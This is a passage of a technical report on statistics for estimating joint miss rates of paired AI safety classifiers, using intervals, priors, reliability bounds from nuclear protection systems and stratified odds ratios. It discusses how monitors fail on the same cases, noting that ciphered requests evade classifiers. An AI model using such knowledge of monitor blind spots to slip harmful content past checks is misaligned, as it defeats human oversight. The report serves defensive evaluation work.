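| Blaker's interval | 0 to 6.2 | 3% |
| Exact interval, two-sided | 0 to 6.8 | 2.5% |

The two estimates disagree because a count of zero would be unsurprising at any odds ratio between them, so the data provide almost no reason to prefer either estimate. The upper limits are more informative because they depend on odds ratios at which a zero would be surprising, but they don't show where below 5 the odds ratio lies.

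### Bounds on the miss rates themselves

A developer who cares about risk can skip the odds ratio and put a limit on the joint miss rate directly. If the true rate is r, the chance that n independent cases contain no joint misses is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 1,000 cases, the limit is 0.30%, which is five times the 0.06% that A and B would have if they were independent.

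The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the limit is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3/t cases that Gottschalk and colleagues calculated come from the same rule. For a two-sided 95% interval, the 3 becomes 3.7.

If a test finds no joint misses in 1,000 cases, no valid 95% upper limit for the joint miss rate can be lower than 0.30%. Suppose a method gave an upper limit of 0.2%. If the true rate were 0.25%, the test would find no joint misses about 8% of the time, and the method's limit would be too low each time. A valid 95% limit can be too low at most 5% of the time. To get an upper limit below 0.30%, a tester needs more cases or an additional assumption.

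The Clopper-Pearson interval (1934) extends this reasoning to any count. If y of n cases are joint misses, the upper limit is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing y or fewer, and the lower limit is the rate at which there would be the same chance of seeing y or more. When y is 0, the lower limit is 0. *Confidence intervals for the COVID-19 neutralizing antibody retention rate* uses this interval because the usual approximations can be poor for proportions near 0 or 1.

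A tester who only wants an upper limit can again use 5% instead of 2.5%. With 1,000 cases, the upper limit is 0.47% after one joint miss, 0.63% after two and 0.77% after three. This limit rises much more gradually than the estimated odds ratio, so one extra joint miss doesn't reverse the conclusion.

The conditional miss rate has a similar limit. B caught all 20 cases that A missed, so the upper limit on B's miss rate for such cases is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%. (The rule of three gives 15%, which is a little too high for so few cases.) The developer can claim with 95% confidence that B catches at least 86% of what A misses, which is useful but lower than B's overall catch rate of 97%. In the other direction, A caught all 30 cases that B missed, so the upper limit on A's miss rate for such cases is 9.5%.

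The 980 cases that A caught do not tighten the limit on B's conditional miss rate. The tester had to go through them only to find the 20 that A missed.

These limits assume that the cases are independent draws from the population the developer cares about. "Exact" describes only the arithmetic. If the 1,000 prompts are variations on 300 ideas, and each classifier treats all variations on an idea alike, the tester effectively has 300 cases, and the limit on the joint miss rate is 1%.

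### Claiming that two classifiers are nearly independent

Failing to find dependence doesn't prove independence. To claim that two classifiers' misses are nearly independent, a tester needs an equivalence test. The tester starts by assuming that the dependence is too large to accept, and makes the claim only if the data rule this out.

Suppose the tester accepts any odds ratio between ½ and 2. For classifiers that miss 2% and 3% of cases, these limits correspond to joint miss rates of 0.03% and 0.11%. The tester runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to reject odds ratios of 2 or more and the other to reject those of ½ or less. Both tests reject only when the whole 90% interval, with 5% at each end, lies between ½ and 2.

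The bounds have to be set before anyone sees the data. Someone who sees an upper limit of 5.4 and then decides that anything below 6 counts as nearly independent has not tested for near independence.

A and B fail on both sides, because their 90% exact interval runs from 0 to 5.4.

The upper limit is lowest when the overlap is zero, and even then it is well above 2, so no result could have passed. The tester can work this out from the totals before counting any joint misses. A failure therefore means that the test set was too small, and it is no evidence that A and B are dependent.

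If the tester only wants to rule out excess joint misses, the lower bound doesn't matter. About 2,600 harmful cases with no joint misses would bring the upper limit below 2. But independent classifiers with these miss rates would average 1.6 joint misses in 2,600 cases, and would have none only about one time in five. The tester needs about 18,000 cases to give independent classifiers an 80% chance of passing. Keeping the lower bound of ½ as well roughly doubles the number of cases needed.

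Setting the bound on the joint miss rate is often easier. A developer who decided beforehand that 0.3% was acceptable could narrowly approve A and B, because the 95% upper limit is 0.299%. This limit doesn't show whether the classifiers are independent, but the developer doesn't need to know that to decide on deployment.

### Objections to exact methods

The most common complaint about exact intervals is that they are too conservative. Mainali and Slud cite a study of single proportions that found the Clopper-Pearson interval extremely conservative. It also found that several popular large-sample intervals behaved erratically, even for surprisingly large samples. *mid P values* describes a long controversy over how to handle the gaps between possible results, especially when comparing two proportions.

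An exact interval that is too wide makes a developer slower to claim that two classifiers catch each other's misses, which is the safer mistake. Someone screening hundreds of pairs for signs of dependence may reasonably prefer the narrower mid-P interval. The choice matters little for A and B, because the upper limit is 5.4 with mid-P and 6.8 with the exact interval, both far above 2.

A more theoretical objection is that exact methods consider only tables with the observed totals, even though the tester never fixed those totals. Ecologists have also faced the opposite objection, that co-occurrence studies should often treat the second species' total as fixed. *A better index for analysis of co-occurrence and similarity* conditions on that total to answer these critics.

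An interval with at least 95% coverage for every possible pair of the two classifiers' miss totals also has at least 95% coverage when those totals vary. Fixing the totals can make the interval wider than necessary, but the coverage guarantee still holds. It also removes the two miss rates from the problem, while methods that keep them have to allow for every value they might take. Most of the objection to fixing the totals doesn't apply to the limits on the joint and conditional miss rates, because the joint limit fixes neither total and the conditional limit fixes only A's.

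Liu raises a different problem, which is that the conditional estimate tends to be too high. He drew 50,000 samples of 100 people from each of three invented populations and averaged the estimates:

| True odds ratio | Average conditional estimate |
|---|---|
| 1.49 | 1.63 |
| 3.36 | 3.76 |
| 9.33 | 11.15 |

Liu proposes to correct this bias with the bootstrap. The analyst draws many new samples from the observed table, with replacement, and calculates the conditional estimate for each. The average of these estimates minus the original estimate is the estimated bias, which the analyst subtracts from the original. In a study of 3,988 young people (our sum of the four published cells), the correction lowers the odds ratio between bullying and depression from 1.92 to 1.90.

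The bootstrap can't help with A and B because it only draws cases that are already in the table, so every new sample would also have no joint misses and an estimate of 0. Liu discards samples with empty cells, which here would be all of them. He acknowledges this limitation and considers it acceptable because empty cells are very rare in the tables he has in mind. The smallest cell in his three populations holds 8% of the people, whereas A and B would jointly miss 0.06% of cases if their misses were independent.

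Bias is also a minor problem for A and B compared with the spread of the estimates. If the classifiers are independent and the totals are 20 and 30, the conditional estimate averages about 1.09 over all possible overlaps. This average is only 9% above the true value of 1, but no individual estimate is close to 1.

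## Bayesian estimates and prior assumptions about dependence

Bayesian methods start from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the tester believes about the miss rates before the test. Updating the prior with the test data gives a posterior distribution. The posterior provides a usable estimate even when there are no joint misses. Unlike exact methods, it also gives the probability that A and B miss the same cases more often than chance. But when there are no joint misses, these results depend heavily on the prior.

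### Prior counts for the four cells

The usual prior for four probabilities that add up to 1 is the Dirichlet distribution. It has one parameter for each cell of the miss table, α₁ to α₄, and each parameter works like a count of imaginary cases. After the test, the posterior is another Dirichlet distribution, with the observed counts added to the imaginary ones. If s is the sum of the four prior counts, the posterior mean of the joint miss rate is

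(a + α₁)/(n + s)

When a is zero and the prior counts are small, this is almost exactly α₁/n, the prior count divided by the number of cases. A tester who puts the same count in every cell gets these results for A and B:

| Prior count in each cell | Mean joint miss rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.30% |
| 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.19% |
| 0.25 | 0.025% | 0.12% |

If the classifiers were independent, the rate would be 0.06%. With a prior count of 1, A and B therefore appear to do worse than independent classifiers, and with 0.25 they appear to do better. A count of 0.6 would give exactly 0.06%. Statisticians have proposed all three counts in the table as neutral starting points, and we can't use the data to choose between them.

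The upper limits of 0.19% and 0.12% are below 0.30%, the lowest that any valid 95% confidence limit can be for this test. They can be lower because they are credible limits, which hold 95% of the time on average over true rates drawn from the prior. For a particular true rate, a credible limit can fail much more often than 5% of the time. At a true rate of 0.2%, for example, about one test in seven would find no joint misses, and both limits would be too low in all of those tests.

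The Dirichlet prior has another weakness. The formula for the joint miss rate uses a and n but leaves out how many cases each classifier missed alone. If A had missed 200 cases and B 300, again with none in common, a prior count of 1 would still give 0.10%, even though independence would predict 60 joint misses. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2002) pointed out in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Software-based Systems* that, for pairs of safety programs with a Dirichlet prior, recording each program's separate failures adds nothing to the estimate of how often both fail.

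### What these priors imply about the odds ratio

Equal prior counts imply that each classifier misses half of all harmful cases on average and that extreme odds ratios are common, even though the counts favour no cell and the median odds ratio is 1. With a count of α in every cell, B's miss rate among the cases A misses and its miss rate among the cases A catches have independent Beta(α, α) distributions. When α is small, these distributions put most of their probability near 0 and 1, so one rate is often near 0 while the other is near 1.

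| Prior count in each cell | 95% range of the odds ratio before the test | Chance that it is above 100 or below 1/100 | Median after the test | 97.5% upper limit after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/167 to 167 | 7% | 1.0 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 1/7,900 to 7,900 | 27% | 0.36 | 4.3 |
| 0.25 | 1/23 million to 23 million | 52% | 0.07 | 3.0 |

A smaller prior count is a stronger assumption about the odds ratio, because a tester who uses a count of 0.25 assumes that extreme dependence, in one direction or the other, is more likely than not.

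The same problem affects Bayesian tests of independence. These tests usually report a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than the other. *A Puzzle of Proportions* (2021) reanalysed 39 tests from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, once with independent beta priors on the two groups' rates and once with a normal prior on the log odds ratio. The two analyses sometimes gave starkly different results.

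The Bayes factor for A and B also depends strongly on the prior. With independent uniform priors, the data are 11 times as probable if the classifiers are independent as if they are dependent. *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values* (2026) uses a standard normal prior on the log odds ratio for the same 39 comparisons. With that prior, the data are only 1.06 times as probable under independence.

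The factor of 11 in favor of independence comes almost entirely from how badly the dependence hypothesis predicts the data under the uniform prior. Under that prior, a dependent B would miss half of A's misses on average and would have only a 1 in 21 chance of catching all 20. If we swap the two classifiers, the factor becomes 16, although the data are the same. *A Puzzle of Proportions* recommends the normal prior as the default, partly because it gives a less extreme result when the counts are extreme, and that choice seems clearly right for rare misses.

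### Priors on the odds ratio itself

A tester can instead choose separate priors for the two miss rates and the odds ratio ψ, which together determine all four cell probabilities. The data provide a lot of information about the miss rates, so their priors matter much less than the prior on ψ.

*Causally Sound Priors for Binary Experiments* (2023) describes a common approach. It models the log odds that B misses a case as β + ½ log ψ if A missed it and β − ½ log ψ if A caught it, where ψ is the odds ratio and β and log ψ have independent normal priors. The paper objects that odds ratios are notoriously hard to understand, so people struggle to choose sensible means and variances. Translating the prior into a range of odds ratios helps. For example, a standard normal prior on log ψ gives a 95% probability that the odds ratio is between 0.14 and 7.1.

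The log-F prior starts from such a range. Its density for β = log ψ is proportional to

e^(mβ/2)/(1 + e^β)^m

and a larger m pulls the odds ratio more strongly towards 1. This is the same as giving ψ/(1 + ψ), which must lie between 0 and 1, a Beta(m/2, m/2) distribution. *Bias in Odds Ratios From Logistic Regression Methods With Sparse Data Sets* suggests choosing m from a 95% range such as 1/40 to 40. Setting m to 2 gives 1/39 to 39, and setting it to 1 gives 1/648 to 648.

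According to *Performance of Firth-and logF-type penalized methods in risk prediction*, Greenland and Mansournia proposed these two settings as defaults because Firth's estimate can fall outside the range between the prior median and the estimate from the data alone. For example, suppose two classifiers each miss 5 of 1,000 cases and have no misses in common. The data alone give an odds ratio of 0 and the prior median is 1, but Firth's method gives 16, as does adding 0.5 to every cell. With a log-F prior and m set to 2, the penalised estimate is 0.95, which is within the range.

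We can update either prior for A and B with the exact probability of no joint misses at each odds ratio. That calculation holds each classifier's total number of misses fixed, so we don't need a prior for their miss rates.

| Prior | 95% range before the test | Median after the test | 95% range after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal on the log odds ratio | 0.14 to 7.1 | 0.63 | 0.11 to 2.9 |
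| Log-F with m = 2 | 0.026 to 39 | 0.39 | 0.013 to 2.9 |

The posterior upper limits agree despite very different prior upper limits, because a large odds ratio would probably have produced at least one joint miss. The posterior lower limits stay close to the prior ones because a test with no joint misses can't distinguish an odds ratio of 0.1 from one of 0.01.

Even the upper limit of 2.9 depends heavily on the priors, since exact methods give upper limits of 5.4 or 6.8. The Bayesian limit is lower because both priors assume that the odds ratio is as likely to be below 1 as above it. Few people who have studied redundant systems would accept that assumption for two classifiers trained on similar data.

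### Using earlier pairs to choose a prior

A better-founded prior would come from measurements of similar pairs. Suppose a developer has tested a dozen pairs of guard models, and their odds ratios centre on 4, with a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale. A normal prior with these values gives A and B's odds ratio a 95% range of 0.56 to 28. After the test, the median is 1.5 and the 95% range is 0.31 to 5.5. If the classifiers miss 2% and 3% of cases, an odds ratio of 5.5 corresponds to a joint miss rate of 0.27%.

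The standard deviation here must measure how much true odds ratios vary between pairs. The raw spread of the twelve estimates would overstate this variation because each estimate also contains sampling error. The standard error of their average would understate it because a new pair can differ from the average. A hierarchical model avoids both problems by estimating the spread between pairs and the error within each pair together.

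It is harder to decide which pairs count as similar. Yang's two pairs gave very different results with the empirical correction and would also lead to very different priors. Those classifiers miss far more cases than A and B do, and the odds ratio may differ at lower miss rates.

Testers who make a Bayesian estimate of the dependence between two classifiers should publish the prior with the posterior, because readers can't interpret the posterior without the prior. *A Feasibility Study to Increase Chronic Hepatitis C Virus RNA Testing* reports both for each risk factor's odds ratio. The study was carried out among clients of homeless services in Amsterdam. Its researchers expected few infections and based each prior on previous studies and expert consensus.

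### Joint failures in two-channel safety systems

Engineers who assess nuclear protection systems have worked on this problem for decades. Their standard case is a one-out-of-two system, in which two channels monitor a plant and either can shut it down. The system fails dangerously only if both channels fail to respond to the same demand, just as a harmful case gets through only if both classifiers miss it.

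Littlewood, Popov and Strigini studied how much the prior matters in such a system. In one example, the assessor knows that channel A fails on 0.1% of demands and channel B on 0.05%, but doesn't know how often both fail. The joint failure rate can be anywhere between 0 and 0.05%. They compared a uniform prior over this range with a Beta(10, 10) prior concentrated around the middle. Both have a mean of 0.025%, at which A fails on half of the demands that B fails on.

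The system then handles 10,000 demands, on which A fails 10 times, B fails 5 times and they never fail together. The median joint failure rate falls to 0.005% under the uniform prior but only to 0.019% under the other prior, which is nearly four times as high. Ignoring the separate failures would have made less difference, giving 0.007% under the uniform prior.

They also found that, paradoxically, a perfect test makes the system look worse. If neither channel fails in the 10,000 demands, the median under the uniform prior rises from 0.025% to 0.042%. This happens because the separate failure rates are treated as known. If A and B certainly fail at those rates, a long run without any failure is most likely when both fail on the same few demands, because there are then fewer demands on which either fails. A tester who treats the marginal miss rates of two classifiers as known can get the same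 misleading result when both do unexpectedly well.

A full prior would describe the uncertainty in both channels' failure rates and in their joint failure rate at once. Popov notes in *Bayesian Reliability Assessment of Legacy Safety-Critical Systems* that such priors involve many counterintuitive dependencies between the components' failure probabilities. Littlewood and colleagues looked for shortcuts and found none that always worked.

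### A conservative bound from limited beliefs

In a later approach called conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the few beliefs they can defend. The method then finds the worst answer that any prior consistent with those beliefs could give.

*Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) examines an argument that Littlewood and Povyakalo had heard from engineers. To show that a system would fail at most once in a million demands, the engineers claimed failure rates of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² for its two channels and multiplied them to get 10⁻⁶. They accepted that the channels might not be independent, but believed that the separate claims were pessimistic enough to compensate for any dependence.

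Littlewood and Povyakalo replace this informal trade with one explicit number, the assessor's doubt d. It is the probability that the channels fail together more often than independent channels would. The bound then takes three steps:

1. With probability 1 − d, the joint failure rate is at most the product, 10⁻⁶. The worst case is exactly 10⁻⁶.
2. With probability d, it is above the product, but it can't exceed the better channel's rate. The worst case is 10⁻⁴.
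3. The expected joint failure rate is therefore at most (1 − d) × 10⁻⁶ + d × 10⁻⁴.

With a doubt of 10%, the bound is 1.09 × 10⁻⁵, about 11 times the engineers' figure. Even a doubt of 1% doubles it.

Testing lowers the bound. If the system handles N demands without a joint failure, the assessor updates both possibilities by Bayes' theorem. The worst case in step 2 also changes. A rate of 10⁻⁴ would probably have caused a failure in a long test, so the most damaging value is now a smaller rate z that could plausibly have escaped notice. Writing π for the product of the two channels' rates, the new bound is the largest value, over all z between π and the better channel's rate, of

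[(1 − d)π(1 − π)ᴺ + dz(1 − z)ᴺ]/[(1 − d)(1 − π)ᴺ + d(1 − z)ᴺ]

After 50,000 demands without a joint failure, a doubt of 10% gives a bound of 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. No amount of testing can lower the bound to 10⁻⁶, because both possibilities in the worst case are at or above that rate. To support a claim of 10⁻⁶, the engineers would need stronger claims for the separate channels. With channel rates of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, whose product is 10⁻⁷, they would need 43,667 failure-free demands at a doubt of 10%, or 1,055 at a doubt of 1%.

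We can apply the same formula to A and B if we suppose that earlier data had already established their miss rates as 2% and 3%:

| Doubt | Bound before the test | Bound after no joint misses in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.25% | 0.064% |
| 50% | 1.03% | 0.088% |
| 90% | 1.81% | 0.17% |

These figures are bounds on the expected joint miss rate, so the true rate could be higher. The bound of 0.064% is barely above the 0.06% for independent classifiers, mainly because a doubt of 10% means assuming a 90% chance that A and B miss the same cases no more often than independent classifiers would.

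A doubt that low is hard to defend for classifiers. Littlewood and Povyakalo cite Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which 23 of 162 pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than independence predicts. That would make the doubt about 14%, but this estimate counts every non-significant pair as no worse than independent, and pairs that rarely fail can't produce a significant result. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini wrote that assessors should normally expect positive correlation. On that view, a doubt well above 50% is a more reasonable starting point for two classifiers of similar design.

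Littlewood and Povyakalo think their method is most useful for challenging other people's claims. A regulator can calculate the largest doubt consistent with a claimed joint rate and the number of tests, and then ask whether the developer has grounds for so little doubt. With channel rates of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ and 10,000 failure-free demands, a claimed joint rate of 10⁻⁶ requires a doubt of no more than 2.4%.

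A conservative bound is reliable only if its assumptions hold. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the worst prior for one claim, such as the chance that the next thousand demands all succeed, may not be the worst for another, such as an upper limit on the failure rate. The formula above also assumes that test cases are independent. Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend the approach to correlated cases and find that a test without failures sometimes gives less confidence than a test with a few, since the lack of failures may only mean that the cases were too similar.

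### A channel that may be perfect

Multiplication is valid in one special case, which Littlewood and Rushby analysed. The Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain has a complex software protection system and a much simpler hard-wired backup. Nobody could credibly claim that the software's roughly 100,000 lines of code were free of faults, but one might claim that the backup was perfect, meaning that it would never fail dangerously because of a design fault.

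Both channels can fail together on a demand only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does. The joint failure rate is then at most the probability that both conditions hold.

These two conditions are independent once p and u are known, so the bound is p × u. If some demands are harder than others, a failure of the complex channel suggests that the current demand is hard. But the simple channel is either perfect or imperfect for all demands, so the difficulty of this one doesn't indicate which it is. The usual reason for not multiplying, that hard cases defeat both channels, therefore doesn't apply to this bound.

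An assessor's beliefs about p and u could still be linked, for example if both teams worked from the same mistaken requirements. Littlewood and Rushby account for this by adding a probability C for common causes, which bounds the system's failure probability at approximately C + p × u. With C at 10⁻⁵, p at 10⁻³ and u at 10⁻², the system fails on at most about 2 × 10⁻⁵ of demands.

The argument stops being useful once the supposedly perfect channel has failed even once. B missed 30 of 1,000 harmful cases, so it is certainly imperfect and u is 1. The bound is then A's own miss rate of 2%, which we already knew. The same is true of any guard model, probe or LLM judge with a known miss. Even if a learned classifier had no known misses, we would have little reason to think it was perfect, because nobody has a formal definition of harmful text to verify it against, and attackers keep looking for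 inputs that its training didn't cover.

The premise could hold for a narrow, precisely defined part of the task. A short rule that blocks every write outside one directory might be simple enough to prove correct, if nothing can bypass it. A developer could then multiply u for that rule by an LLM judge's miss rate on such writes. The result would not extend to other harmful actions. Over a whole test, a set of rules can be far from perfect, as Yang's rule filter was when it missed 75 of 560.

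The developer would still need a value for u. In *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues suggest basing that value on the operating record of similar earlier systems. Developers of AI safeguards have little data of that kind.

### How much of the answer comes from the prior

Supporters of Bayesian methods argue that any decision based on sparse data relies on assumptions, and that a prior at least makes them explicit. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini call the dependence on priors both the method's basic difficulty and its basic advantage. A developer who multiplies two miss rates to estimate the joint miss rate has assumed independence with complete certainty, perhaps without noticing. If the developer states the assumption as a prior, a colleague or regulator can dispute it. The posterior is also easier to use in a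 decision than a confidence interval, because it gives the probability of each joint miss rate, which the developer can consider alongside the harm that rate would cause.

A Bayesian estimate of the joint miss rate can depend heavily on the prior. After 1,000 test cases, the posterior mean for A and B is 0.10% if the tester started with 1 imaginary case per cell, and 0.025% if the tester started with 0.25. A reader who sees only the result will attribute it to the test, which is a good reason never to publish such an estimate without its prior. The problem is smaller for the upper limits, because the data constrain them.

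Sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation with several plausible priors, can separate the two. This section has used six priors that imply a distribution for A and B's odds ratio, three with equal cell counts and three placed directly on the odds ratio. After the test, all six give less than a 1% chance that the odds ratio is above 10, so the tester can report with some confidence that the classifiers are less dependent than Yang's two judges. But the probability that the odds ratio is above 1 ranges from 13% to 70% depending on the prior, so the tester can't tell from this test whether A and B miss together more or less often than chance.

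The analysis covers only the priors that someone thought to include. If all of them assume independent test cases, or treat the test set as typical of real attacks, their agreement is not evidence for those assumptions. Including every possible prior would not solve the problem, because one of them assigns probability 1 to B missing everything A misses in the long run, and no finite test without joint misses would change its estimate of 2%. The tester therefore has to exclude some priors, for reasons that come from outside the test. When a tester can't choose between the remaining priors, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini suggest adopting the most pessimistic.

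The choice of prior count would matter far less with more joint misses. Prior counts of 1 and 0.25 give estimated joint miss rates that differ by a factor of four when the test finds no joint misses, but they would differ by only about 7% if a larger test found ten.

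## Shared difficulty and dependence within groups of cases

So far, "more often than chance" has meant more often than the product of the two overall miss rates. That comparison treats every harmful case as equally hard to catch, but a request in plain English is much easier to flag than the same request in a cipher. Two classifiers with nothing else in common may both struggle with the cipher, and their misses will then coincide more often than the product of their miss rates.

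A tester can ask whether classifiers A and B miss the same cases more often than they would if their misses were independent, either across all cases or among equally difficult ones. The two answers can differ. For example, A and B might share more misses than expected across all cases but fewer than expected among equally difficult ones.

### Eckhardt and Lee's model

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out how much overlap difficulty alone produces. They imagined drawing programs at random from all those that programmers might write to one specification, and defined θ(x) as the share of these programs that fail on input x. For classifiers, θ(x) is the probability that a randomly drawn classifier misses case x. The joint miss rate then follows in four steps:

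1. Two classifiers drawn independently both miss case x with probability θ(x)².
2. Averaged over the cases that arrive, their joint miss rate is E[θ²].
3. Each classifier's expected miss rate is E[θ], so independence predicts a joint rate of E[θ]².
4. The variance of θ is E[θ²] − E[θ]², so the joint miss rate is E[θ]² + Var(θ).

A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same for practically every case. Varying difficulty therefore makes the average joint miss rate higher than the product. Dividing by E[θ]² shows that the ratio of joint misses to the number expected by chance is 1 + (SD(θ)/E[θ])², where SD is the standard deviation.

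Suppose that two classifiers each miss 1% of easy cases and 20% of hard ones, that 10% of cases are hard, and that their misses are independent within each group. In 100,000 harmful cases we would expect:

| Group | Both miss | Only the first misses | Only the second misses | Neither misses | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 891 | 891 | 88,209 | 1 |
| Hard | 400 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 1 |
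| All | 409 | 2,491 | 2,491 | 94,609 | 6.2 |

Each classifier misses 2.9% of all cases, so if their misses were independent, we would expect 84 joint misses. There are 409, or 4.9 times as many, because hard cases make up 69% of the first classifier's misses but 10% of all cases. The second classifier therefore misses 14% of the cases the first one misses, instead of 2.9%.

As more classifiers are added, the joint miss rate becomes a larger multiple of the rate independence predicts. A third classifier with the same miss rates lowers the joint miss rate to 0.08%, which is 33 times the prediction. Nearly all the cases that all three miss are hard, so each further classifier catches only about 80% of those that remain.

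Misses can be dependent even when every case has low difficulty. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and each of the rest causes at most a tenth of the programs to fail. The average failure rate is about 0.02%. Their figures imply that two programs would fail together about 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, because the failures are concentrated on 1% of the inputs. When misses are rare, the standard deviation of difficulty can easily be many times the mean.

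The formula describes an average over pairs, and a particular pair can be far from it. A rule filter returns the same verdict on a case every time, so it either always misses the case or always catches it. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an example with four possible programs and five possible demands. Two randomly drawn programs fail together on 0.37% of demands, about 110 times the rate under independence. But one of the four programs never shares a failure with any of the others, while two of them fail on exactly the same demands, which make up 0.85% of the total. Eckhardt and Lee also point out that two programs can have no failures in common even if every input is equally difficult.

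Difficulty also depends on how the classifiers are built. Text written in cipher is hard for guard models trained on plain text but might be easy for one trained on ciphers.

### Classifiers that find different cases hard

Eckhardt and Lee draw both programs from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams develop by different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B. The two classifiers miss case x together with probability θ_A(x)θ_B(x), and averaging over cases gives

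joint miss rate = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance replaces the variance and, unlike a variance, can be negative. If the cases that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the two classifiers miss the same case less often than independent classifiers would.

Suppose the first classifier misses 20% of requests in cipher and 1% of everything else, while the second misses 20% of requests inside long documents and 1% of everything else. If each kind makes up 10% of cases, with no overlap, both classifiers miss 2.9% overall, as before. Their joint miss rate is now 0.048% instead of 0.409%, and the pooled odds ratio is 0.56, although the odds ratio within each kind of case is still 1.

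Littlewood and Miller showed that diverse methods lower the probability of simultaneous failure. For a pair, (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, so E[θ_Aθ_B] is at most the average of E[θ_A²] and E[θ_B²]. A mixed pair therefore has a joint miss rate no higher than the average of the rates for a pair built by method A and a pair built by method B. Its rate can still be higher than that of two classifiers built by the better method, if that method is much better. Littlewood and Rushby add that these results don't help to quantify the benefit for any particular system.

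### The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio

If a tester can sort the cases into groups of similar difficulty, the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio summarises the dependence within them. For groups numbered i, each with nᵢ cases, it is

Σ(aᵢdᵢ/nᵢ) / Σ(bᵢcᵢ/nᵢ)

In the table of easy and hard cases, both sums are 264.8, so the result is 1, the correct value within each group.

Yang's rule filter and LLM judge show how the formula handles empty cells. The 560 harmful actions came from three sources: the benchmark used to tune the rules, a later set from the same project, and an external set about cloud and infrastructure attacks that the rules don't target. We can reconstruct the three tables from Yang's published miss rates, correlations and odds ratios:

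| Source | Both miss | Only the filter misses | Only the judge misses | Neither misses | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning benchmark | 0 | 8 | 11 | 110 | 0 |
| Later set | 6 | 15 | 41 | 282 | 2.8 |
| External set | 1 | 45 | 0 | 41 | infinite |
| All | 7 | 68 | 52 | 433 | 0.86 |

Two of the three odds ratios are unusable by themselves, but the formula can still include those groups because it never takes the logarithm of a single group's odds ratio or divides by a single cell. The tuning benchmark adds nothing to the numerator and 8 × 11/129 = 0.68 to the denominator. The external set adds 0.47 to the numerator and nothing to the denominator. With the later set included, the totals are 5.39 and 2.47, which gives an odds ratio of 2.18. No continuity correction is needed, and adding 0.5 to every cell of ten groups would add five joint misses that never occurred.

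The pooled odds ratio of 0.86 suggests that the filter and the judge miss slightly different cases, while the odds ratio stratified by source suggests that they tend to miss the same ones. The external set accounts for the difference. The filter misses 53% of it and the judge misses one case in 87, whereas on the other two sets the filter misses 6% and the judge 12%. Different sources are hard for the two classifiers, which lowers the pooled odds ratio, as in Littlewood and Miller's model. The evidence for dependence within sources is weak (p = 0.17). Grouping by source makes little difference for Yang's two judges, whose odds ratio falls from 15.2 to 12.8.

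### No joint misses in any group

If no group contains a joint miss, every term in the numerator is zero and the Mantel-Haenszel estimate is 0. Stratifying therefore can't produce a usable estimate for A and B, but it can change how surprising their lack of joint misses is.

Suppose the tester marked 100 of the 1,000 cases as hard before the test. A missed 12 of the hard cases and 8 of the others, while B missed 20 and 10. If their misses are independent within each group, we would expect 12 × 20/100 + 8 × 10/900 = 2.5 joint misses, compared with the 0.6 expected from the totals alone. The probability of seeing no joint misses falls from 54% to 5%. The exact one-sided upper limit on an odds ratio common to both groups is 1.02, compared with 5.4 for the undivided table.

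The same count of zero joint misses is now modest evidence that A and B miss different cases among those of similar difficulty. It adds almost no information about risk, because at these miss rates a within-group odds ratio of 1.02 implies a joint miss rate of about 0.25%, while a pooled odds ratio of 5.4 implies 0.27%.

A single joint miss among the hard cases would give a pooled odds ratio of 1.7 and a Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio of 0.32. A tester who pooled all the cases could then correctly report that the classifiers miss together more often than chance, while one who compared cases within groups could correctly report that they do so less often.

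The tester has to choose the groups without looking at the joint misses, because otherwise they could easily find a grouping that gives the answer they prefer. Very fine groups don't help, because a group in which one classifier misses nothing adds zero to both sums. If every case forms its own group, both sums are zero and the formula gives 0/0.

### Testing whether the groups agree

A single odds ratio is a fair summary only if the groups have roughly the same odds ratio, which the Breslow-Day test checks. For each group, the test calculates the number of joint misses expected under the common odds ratio, given that group's totals. It then squares the difference between the observed and expected counts, divides by the variance, and adds up the results across groups. With K groups, the sum approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom.

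For the rule filter and the judge, the expected counts are 1.3, 5.1 and 0.7, and the observed counts are 0, 6 and 1. The sum is 2.3 and the p-value is about 0.3. The test does not detect a difference among the odds ratios of 0, 2.8 and infinity, because counts this small would vary that much by chance.

Yang found no significant disagreement for nine of the ten pairs of classifiers. The exception was a pair of judges (p = 0.026). Two versions of the model behind one of these judges had answered in proportions that differed across the three sets. The test can't be computed for A and B because the common estimate is 0, which makes the expected number of joint misses and its variance 0 in both groups.

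### Estimating difficulty from other classifiers

A case's source and topic indicate its difficulty only roughly. A tester with several classifiers can instead score each case by the fraction of classifiers that miss it, group cases with similar scores, and apply the Mantel-Haenszel formula across the groups.

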